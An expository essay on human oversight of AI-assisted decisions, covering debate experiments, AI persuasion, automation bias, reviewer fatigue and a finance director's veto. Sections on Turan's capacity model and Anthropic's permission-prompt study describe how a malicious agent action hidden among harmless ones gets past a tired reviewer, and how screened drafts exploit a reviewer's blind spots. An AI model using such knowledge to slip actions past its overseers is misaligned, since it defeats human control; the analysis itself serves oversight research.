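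She is then right in 80 cases out of 100, which is what her check would have achieved without the test. Her own evidence is worth 10 extra correct decisions, while theirs is still worth nothing to her. (Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that private evidence can upset the exact balance that leaves a reviewer indifferent, so in other cases she might gain something.)

The departments' uncertainty about her threshold can help her more. Say they don't know whether she requires 50% or 80%. A test designed for 50% gets 60 proposals approved if she is lenient and none if she is strict, while a test designed for 80% gets 37.5 approved either way. They choose the stricter test unless they think she is more than 62.5% likely to be lenient. A lenient director then gets much better evidence than she required, just as a generous director gets a smaller budget request if the departments think she might be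 strict.

The departments may also be wrong about how many proposals are good. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how often defendants are guilty, facing a judge who does. Suppose the city's departments design their test for a share of 30% good proposals when the true share is 25%. A proposal that passes then has only a 44% chance of being good, and the director rejects everything. If they cautiously design the test for 25% when the true share is 30%, she approves 53 proposals, 56% of them good. She now gains from the test because the departments had to leave a margin for error.

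### Choosing the proposal and the evidence together

Unlike the prosecutor, who can't change what counts as a conviction, a department requesting money can choose how much to ask for. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who chooses both the proposal and the evidence. It builds on Romer and Rosenthal's model of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but assumes that neither side initially knows which outcome would be best for the reviewer.

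The departments want to spend 10 million more than last year. The director's ideal budget depends on the state of the flood defences, which nobody has inspected. It could be anywhere from 6 million less to 10 million more than last year's, with all values equally likely. Each side's loss grows with the square of the budget's distance from its ideal, so the director will accept any increase up to twice the one she expects to be ideal.

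| What the study tells her | Plan the departments submit | Chance that it passes | Average extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no study) | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Only whether her ideal is above −3.3 | 6.7 | 83% | 5.6 |
| Her exact ideal, which she keeps to herself | 6.7 | 42% | 2.8 |

Without a study, she expects her ideal to be 2 and accepts a plan for 4. The middle row shows the best study the departments could commission. One time in six, it finds the defences so sound that she should want deep cuts, and last year's budget carries over. Otherwise, it rules that out, which raises her expected ideal to 3.3, and she accepts a plan for 6.7.

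In both of these rows, she is on average exactly as well off as with last year's budget. She gains only in the bottom row, where she knows enough to veto every plan that would leave her worse off. The departments would avoid giving her such a study, because she would veto their plan more than half the time.

Partial disclosure helps the proposer when the two sides might disagree sharply. In this example, the director's lowest possible ideal has to be below −3.3. If the range ran from −2 to 10, the departments could get 8 million without a study, and it wouldn't be worth risking a veto for a little more. Proposers who mind risk less reveal more. If the departments' loss grew only in proportion to distance, they would commission a study whenever there was any chance that the director wanted cuts.

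Kim and colleagues find that it makes no difference in this setting whether the study comes before or after the proposal. But the departments must commit to the study. If they already knew the state of the defences and just told the director, she would have no reason to believe them, because they want more spending whatever the truth is.

The director's record would look good, even though she gains nothing on average. She approves five plans in six, each backed by truthful evidence. She vetoes a plan only when no increase would have been acceptable to her, so none of her vetoes blocks a worthwhile compromise.

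### Do opposed arguments help?

Each of these models has only one source of evidence. If a test leaves the director at exactly 50%, the slightest further evidence against the proposal makes her reject it. A critic who could supply such evidence would therefore force the departments to offer a better test.

Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this for AI in 2018. In *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker AI system judges between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges have been less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This is a harsher test of consultancy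 than using an adviser who is usually right, so the comparison may overstate debate's advantage.

Early results were mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Later experiments found that debate beat consultancy if the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of setting, and ran debates with the answers swapped between the two sides so that position didn't favour either. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and tuning the debaters to be more persuasive improved the results further. But when the debaters had no extra information, later work found that debate did not consistently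 beat letting the judge answer without one.

Two more recent experiments asked people for their opinion before and after seeing the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words.

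| Topic | What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after a consultancy. The gain in the science experiment looks large partly because the debate group started 10 percentage points below the consultancy group, and below the 50% that guessing would give. Judging by the percentages, only about 90 people saw a debate and 80 a consultancy, so the final gap of 9 points could be due to chance.

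People who saw a debate still made many mistakes. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time on both true and false statements, her approval multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 1.4. In the opening example, the finance director's approval multiplied the odds by 9.5.

Groups did better in Carro and colleagues' experiment when the researchers combined their members' judgements, but discussion made little difference. The accuracy of a vote weighted by each person's confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people then discussed the debate in a group, their individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

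Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were also more accurate, with 74% right compared with 61% overall. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that neither its judges' confidence nor their experience predicted their accuracy.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably in Carro and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If the city's automated check is a language model, giving it arguments from both sides could make its judgments worse. Engels and colleagues, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared debate with three other ways for a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. At a fixed gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but all four methods did worse as the stronger system improved.

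Mathematical guarantees for debate don't show how much it helps a fallible reviewer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that earlier proofs define the right answer as whatever the human judges it to be. It offers guarantees for humans who can make mistakes, but these depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human performs the check incorrectly, and both rates must be measured for each application.

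### When one side argues better

Opposing arguments may not cancel out if one side is much more persuasive. For example, a department might use an AI system to argue for its plan while the plan's critics write their own objections.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

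The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and message length.

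The AI systems normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 under these limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

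In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and an AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who could be compared, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would not help a finance director who has to decide the same week, because she can't easily reverse an approval once the city has signed the contracts.

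The experiments show that a fluent stream of claims can change opinions whether or not the claims are accurate, but they didn't measure how often an AI system could get a bad proposal past a professional. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers about political questions, most of which have no agreed answer. A finance director can ask for the accounts, consult colleagues and take a day to check a figure, and she has to answer for her decision. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test how much any of this helps. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

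The results also show a limit of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Their reviewer is never worse off for listening, because she knows exactly how often the test passes a bad proposal. A reviewer who can't tell accurate claims from false ones doesn't have that protection. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that people who are regularly harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational.

### Explanations attached to advice

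Many AI systems explain their recommendations, which could help a reviewer notice bad advice or make her more likely to accept whatever they recommend. Suppose an explanation raises her acceptance of good recommendations from 80% to 90% and of bad ones from 40% to 50%. Her approval is then weaker evidence that a recommendation is good, because it multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead of 2.

The consultancy experiments come close to testing this, because a consultancy is a recommendation with one-sided reasons. In the COVID-19 experiment, people's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant disagreed with their initial view. Among those whose initial views matched mainstream science, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. After a debate, their confidence matched their accuracy better.

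Better explanations can make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives one reason from an experiment with human consultants: many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

These results suggest that one-sided explanations mostly make people agree more, but the effect of the explanation can't be separated from that of the recommendation. That would require a group that saw the same recommendation without reasons, which Carro and colleagues' experiment, for one, did not have. The consultants were also arguing for an assigned answer, and a system that explains its honest reasons might do less harm when it is wrong.

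*Confirmation bias* also reports that researchers trained models to debate and compared debate with several alternatives. The strongest alternative was double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from the judge hearing both cases, even if neither side answers the other.

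## What human reviewers miss

A judge who hears both cases can still miss an error that neither side mentions, and the finance director has to find such errors herself. Most of the examples so far gave her a fixed chance of finding them, but in practice that chance depends on whether an automated system has already recommended the plan, how often she sees a bad one, how many plans she has already read, and how a veto would affect her reputation. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, radiologists and programmers. Few of them hold a formal veto, but they also have to spot somebody else's mistakes.

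### Following an automated recommendation

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, explain that people make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other sources, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. The director makes an error of commission if she approves closing a sound bridge because the AI system recommended it. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks an illegal fee because the automated check raised no alarm.

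*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the director follows the system without reading the engineer's report on her desk, which says the bridge is sound. In the strong form, she reads the report and follows the system anyway. More time to read might prevent the weak form but would do little to prevent the strong one.

Romeo and Conti trace the bias partly to people's tendency to save mental effort. The harder a recommendation is to verify, the more readily people accept it, especially when their workload is heavy. People also come to trust a system that is usually right, which makes them less likely to check it when it is wrong.

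One review covers 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. The experimenters most often measured how many people agreed with a wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from one of these experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

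| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm, because it also includes the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. A comparison with people working alone would separate the harm from the help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made such a comparison, and they were less accurate with wrong AI advice than at baseline.

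Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%.

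The lower score also includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group did overall, they scored only about 62% on the cases with planted errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

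A warning about particular recommendations can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 in which three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, although the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. But the traffic light is also an automated recommendation. If the rating models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, as Li and Hai's results suggest they often will, the light may be green for a recommendation that contains a serious error.

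A reviewer with a final veto is also at a disadvantage because she normally sees the recommendation before she forms her own view. Romeo and Conti report that in an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw the system's suggestion first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that showing doctors the AI system's advice first improved their accuracy overall, but also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who judged first tended to stick to their own opinion if the system disagreed and to trust it too much afterwards if it agreed.

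Experience protects reviewers against some of these errors but not others. In the mammogram study, less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a suggested risk category that was too high, but errors of omission were about equally common in all three groups. In another study in the review, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing what an AI system had missed than noticing its false alarms. The city's director could likewise overlook a missing flood barrier, because the plan would contain nothing about it to object to.

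### When people overrule the system

Three of the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review of automation bias (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Selten and colleagues, and Bashkirova and Krpan) found no general tendency to follow the system. People in these experiments followed advice mainly when it confirmed what they already believed. The review probably understates how often people overrule a system, because Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias and overreliance.

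Overruling a system does not always correct it. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment, participants used a score to help them decide whether to end teachers' contracts. When scores were low, they were more inclined to dismiss teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than Dutch teachers with similar scores. Using their own judgement made their decisions less fair.

A reviewer who is critical of only some kinds of proposal may be easier to predict than one who accepts everything. If the finance director believes sports halls are a waste of money and road repairs are not, the departments can expect her to question a good proposal for a hall and pass a bad one for road repairs. Her overall rate of false passes could be low while her rate for roads is high, and the departments can put their weakest items where she is least critical.

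We also can't judge how careful a reviewer is by what she says about AI. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI system, but relied on it anyway. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew very little about AI were the most reluctant to use it, people who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and people who knew a lot struck the best balance. A short course on AI could therefore lead a sceptical director to rely on it too much.

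### Errors that seldom appear

Reviewers can miss errors because errors are rare, even when nobody gives them bad advice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people searching images become much less accurate when they seldom find anything. They were thinking of tasks such as checking luggage for knives and mammograms for tumours.

Two changes in behaviour seem to be responsible. According to earlier work summarised in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people give up sooner when they haven't found a target, and they need stronger evidence before they report one. They therefore find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. In the baseline model, both *a* and *e* rise, so the director passes more good plans and more bad ones.

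Much of this is a reasonable way to save time, since a long search usually turns up nothing when targets are rare. But people find it hard to stop doing it when a miss would be serious, and reminding themselves that the task is important has surprisingly little effect. Breast screening misses around 20% or 30% of cancers, and rarity may account for about half of these misses, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

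The effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit of fewer errors. Mitroff and Biggs studied search performance over millions of trials in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

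To see what this could mean, take 100,000 bags. If 1% contain a certain item and players miss 8% of those, 80 items get through. If only 0.1% contain it and players miss 73%, 73 items get through. The item has become ten times rarer, but almost as many get past the players. (This treats the two averages as if they applied at exactly these frequencies, and the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.)

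Receiving better plans could have a similar effect on the finance director. In the earlier calculation, with 98 good plans in every 100, she judged as accurately as before and stopped 1.8 of the 2 bad ones. If she now misses half of the bad plans because she rarely sees one, 1 gets through for every 100 reviewed. The city is still better off than when 20 plans in 100 were bad and 2 of them passed, but five times as many bad plans get through as we would predict from her old error rate.

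The game also suggests that the director can develop a blind spot even if she sees as many bad plans overall as before. The players saw plenty of common illegal items and still missed the rare ones. If the automated check removes nearly all arithmetic errors but no exaggerated benefits, she may stay alert to exaggeration but lose the habit of checking the sums.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) gives a more hopeful explanation for some of these misses. People respond faster when targets are rare, and sometimes they press the wrong button before they have finished thinking. Letting them correct their last answer makes such misses much less common. This helps a reviewer only if she has noticed something and can still withdraw her approval.

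All of these experiments used images, which people search in seconds. A budget takes hours to read, and a bad one may contain several clues. It is therefore less certain how much rarity weakens the review of documents, although one study of programmers, described below, suggests that it does.

### Too many cases to review

When reviewers miss errors, a cautious city can make outcomes less safe by sending them more cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models why. In the model, an AI agent proposes actions on a computer, such as deleting files or publishing code. A software *guard* gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer.

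Turan assumes that the reviewer gets tired. After ℓ reviews, she recognises a dangerous action with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. After that, her reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

A lower threshold means that the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through by itself. But it also sends the reviewer more harmless actions, and she is then more tired when a dangerous one arrives. Turan simulated the result with 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, and a language model that scored the less clear-cut cases:

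| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These failure rates are high because Turan chose mostly difficult cases. But in every row, the reviewer protects the system better when she sees about two-thirds of the actions than when she sees them all.

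The same formula applies to the city. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are bad, and a risk score picks out 40 plans that include 16 of the bad ones. The director has a capacity of 25 and reads plans in no particular order. If she reads only those 40, she catches about 15 bad plans and misses 5. If she reads all 100, she catches about 11 and misses 9.

But if she reads all 100 in order of risk, she catches about 16, slightly more than by reading only the 40. She is still fresh for the riskiest plans, and reading the rest while tired can only add to what she has caught. In this model, extra plans lower her total only when she reads them before the riskier ones. A finance director can avoid this by sorting her plans by risk first, but an agent's reviewer usually can't, because she has to approve each action before the agent can continue.

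An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalates only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. After that, the reviewer tires too, and by about 250 the attack succeeds roughly 80% of the time, the same as the maximum under the stricter guard. A city department could exploit fatigue in a similar way, without breaking any rule, by submitting its weakest plan last on a busy day.

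Turan says the model assumes fatigue instead of measuring it, so the best escalation rates are not estimates for real people. The modelled reviewer never recovers, although a real one could take a break. She also starts out perfect, which makes the results too optimistic. If she never tired, the penalties Turan assigns to each kind of mistake would favour escalating almost everything.

What counts as a miss also depends on who decides. Turan labelled the actions himself, then asked a language model to label them as three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer who passes an action that a colleague would have stopped may be more tolerant of risk rather than less attentive.

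### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue". A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to show that manual approval works badly.

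A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Suppose that 3% of commands are harmful. A user who rejects only the harmful ones approves 97% of commands, and so does a user who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random. To tell them apart, we need to know how many of the harmful commands each user rejects.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Even if the testers had approved every safe command, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a command was safe by less than 1.2, compared with 9.5 for the finance director in the opening example.

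The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's model also assumes a decline, but from a very different starting point, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command among many safe ones, so rarity probably played a part.

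The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers had blocked 15% of those, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the check missed. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. In this experiment, people found it hardest to spot the commands that software had also missed, and those are the ones that reach a final reviewer.

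However, the testers were not protecting their own work, and approving the command had no consequences. Programmers may take more care with their own files. The automated check also did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests than in this experiment, letting through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review risky changes to important systems.

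Records of real use suggest that many people would rather not see the prompts. In the August post, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the software to stop asking about a type of command. About half had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of those rules allow practically any command. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

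The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely, which seems plausible, since plans arrive less often and describe the whole task. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. Either way, the 97% approval rate for individual requests is weak evidence of how a director would review a few complete budgets each year.

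Reviewers can also trust an agent's plan too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Dhanorkar and colleagues' study of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan, and they took code to be correct if it passed the automated tests. They also became less familiar with the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to find and fix.

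Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more work a system does, the less practice its human operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A finance director who used to draft budgets knows where the figures come from. If the AI system drafts every budget, her successor may never learn this. Unlike the tiredness in Turan's model, this lack of knowledge doesn't go away with rest.

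### A reviewer who wants to look competent

A reviewer may also notice a problem and approve the plan anyway. *Partisanship and the Effectiveness of Oversight* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2008) models an executive who proposes a policy and an overseer who can veto it. Both want what the public wants, but they care much more about appearing competent. A competent executive or overseer always knows whether a new policy is right, an incompetent one can only guess, and neither is sure which kind they are. The public judges them before anyone learns whether the policy was right.

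The executive moves first, so the overseer knows what he believes when she decides. If she vetoes his proposal, the public learns that they disagree. Two competent politicians would never disagree, so at least one of them must be incompetent. If the executive has the better reputation, the public will mostly suspect the overseer.

In an invented example, 80% of executives and 50% of overseers are competent. The overseer has a private hint about whether she is competent, and the hint is right 80% of the time. A right policy is better than the status quo by 1, and a wrong one is worse by 2. The executive proposes the new policy whenever he thinks it is right, so 90% of proposals are right.

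If the overseer disagrees with a proposal and her hint is favourable, the proposal has only a 50% chance of being right, and the public would be better off if she vetoed it. If she vetoed every such proposal, she would stop 4.5 of the 10 wrong proposals in every 100, along with 4.5 right ones. But the public would then estimate her chance of being competent at 44% after a veto and 51% after an approval. She therefore approves everything and doesn't use what she knows.

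An overseer who also wants to damage the executive's reputation can make better decisions. In the example, a veto would leave his reputation at 44% instead of 84%, a much larger loss than hers. If she cares about harming his reputation about 16% as much as protecting her own, the two effects cancel out and she can decide on the merits. If she cares more than that, she has a reason to veto good proposals too. Fox and Van Weelden conclude that moderate partisanship can make oversight more effective. They contrast this with a model by Glazer in which the overseer is the executive's direct opponent in the next election and voters learn nothing from her criticism.

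The result also depends on how likely the executive seems to be competent. If only 50% of executives were competent, a veto based on a favourable hint would raise the overseer's reputation to 67%, and she would be tempted to veto too often. Fox and Van Weelden find that an overseer who cares only about her own reputation becomes obstructive under some conditions. In those cases, an overseer who wants the executive to look good would do a better job.

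In Prendergast's model, a subordinate agrees with his superior because she judges his work, whereas here the reviewer with the veto agrees with the person she is supposed to check. A finance director who reviews an AI system with an excellent record could do the same, because her superiors may assume she is wrong if she overrules it.

A reviewer who never uses her veto may therefore be keeping her objections to herself. If she expects disagreeing to hurt her, more training won't give her a reason to speak up unless it also improves her reputation or her superiors wait for the results before they judge her.

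### A legal duty to stay alert

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of these weaknesses by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

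Awareness can help somewhat. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people who learned that the AI system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, which led to better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. In the 2025 trial, however, planted errors still lowered the scores of the trained physicians. Awareness of automation bias also doesn't address the reviewer's workload or her reputation.

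Mitchell and colleagues object that human-oversight policies describe what overseers must be able to do, but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision. They cite Green's 2022 criticism of such policies, among other work. They propose keeping human oversight and giving it as much attention as the AI system's own abilities. Developers would design systems around the limits of human attention, and employers would give reviewers breaks and chances to practise their skills.

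## What a pass proves when proposals are selected for passing

In the opening example, the finance director's approval raised the chance that a plan was good from 80% to 97.4%. That calculation assumed that each department wrote and submitted one plan. A department with an AI system can instead write ten versions of a plan in an afternoon and submit the one the director is most likely to accept. Her approval is then weaker evidence that the plan is good, even if she is just as careful as before.

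### Ten drafts instead of one

Suppose again that 80% of projects are good, and that the director passes 95% of the drafts for good projects and a share *e* = 10% of the drafts for bad ones. A bad project stays bad however the department presents it, but some drafts hide its faults better than others. The department can predict her verdict on any draft. It screens *k* drafts and submits one that will pass, if there is one. If the drafts pass or fail independently of each other, a bad project gets through with probability

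1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

| Drafts screened | Bad projects that pass | Accepted projects that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 19% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 90.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 82.0% |

With ten drafts, her approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by about 1.5, instead of 9.5. With enough drafts, everything passes, and the share of good projects falls to the 80% the city would get without a review.

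The one benefit of screening is that the good projects she used to reject now get through too. For every 100 projects, screening ten drafts leads her to accept 4 more good ones and 11 more bad ones. The city benefits overall if the harm from a bad project is less than about 36% of the benefit from a good one.

The department can do this only if the director's mistakes are predictable. If she misses 10% of bad drafts because her attention lapses at random, no program can predict which ones she will miss. But suppose she always notices wrong sums, illegal fees and missing costs, and never notices exaggerated benefits. If exaggerated benefits are the only fault in one bad draft out of ten, she still misses 10% of unselected bad drafts. A department that screens its drafts will pick those, so every bad project she accepts will have exaggerated benefits. Rereading the accepted plans won't help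 her, because she will miss the same fault again.

A department that is allowed to resubmit can reach the same 65% in ten tries without predicting anything, even when her lapses are random.

Poor predictions make screening less effective. Suppose a program correctly predicts her verdict for 80% of the drafts she would pass and 80% of those she would fail. She would fail most bad drafts, so even one that the program recommends has only a 31% chance of passing. If the program only answers yes or no, writing more drafts can't raise this figure. With ten drafts, about 93% of accepted projects would be good.

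Screening also achieves less when drafts share faults. If every draft of a project omits the same cost, ten drafts are no better than one. If this is true of half of all projects and the other half have independent drafts, 38% of bad projects pass and 91% of accepted projects are good.

Drafts by the same AI system probably have a lot in common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study in which an automated checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. But checkers of that type mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and some problems may be harder to check than others.

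### More attempts and more false passes

With mathematics problems, researchers can count false passes directly. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem. An automated verifier passed a solution if its final answer matched the answer key. Three mathematicians then rechecked 100 passed solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two AI judges rechecked larger samples.

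| Attempts needed | Mathematicians: false passes | First AI judge | Second AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The first group contains problems where one of the first two solutions passed and the other failed, so these figures leave out the easiest problems. With 100 solutions in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. Since all of these solutions matched the answer key, most of the faults were presumably in the reasoning. The AI judges also found more false passes after more attempts, but they flagged at most about half as many as the mathematicians did.

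Rao and colleagues explain the increase with a formula. Let α be the chance that a single attempt is correct, and ε the chance that the verifier passes an incorrect one. If the verifier passes every correct solution, then

P(incorrect | pass) = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

This is the baseline formula for a review, rearranged to give the share of passing solutions that are bad. With ε at 5%, that share is about 5% when the model solves a problem half the time, 31% when it solves it one time in ten, and 71% when it solves it one time in fifty.

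The number of attempts matters, even though it isn't in the formula, because problems that need many attempts tend to be the ones the model can't solve. With only two attempts, few of those problems would produce a pass. In the city, a project that passes with its first draft is 97.4% likely to be good. If its first draft would have failed and its second passes, the likelihood falls to 68%, and if only the third passes, it falls to 10%. In each case the director sees one polished plan and doesn't know how many drafts the department threw away.

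If each draft instead had an 80% chance of being good, regardless of what happened to earlier drafts, the first to pass would be 97.4% likely to be good, even after nine failures. More attempts would produce more good plans.

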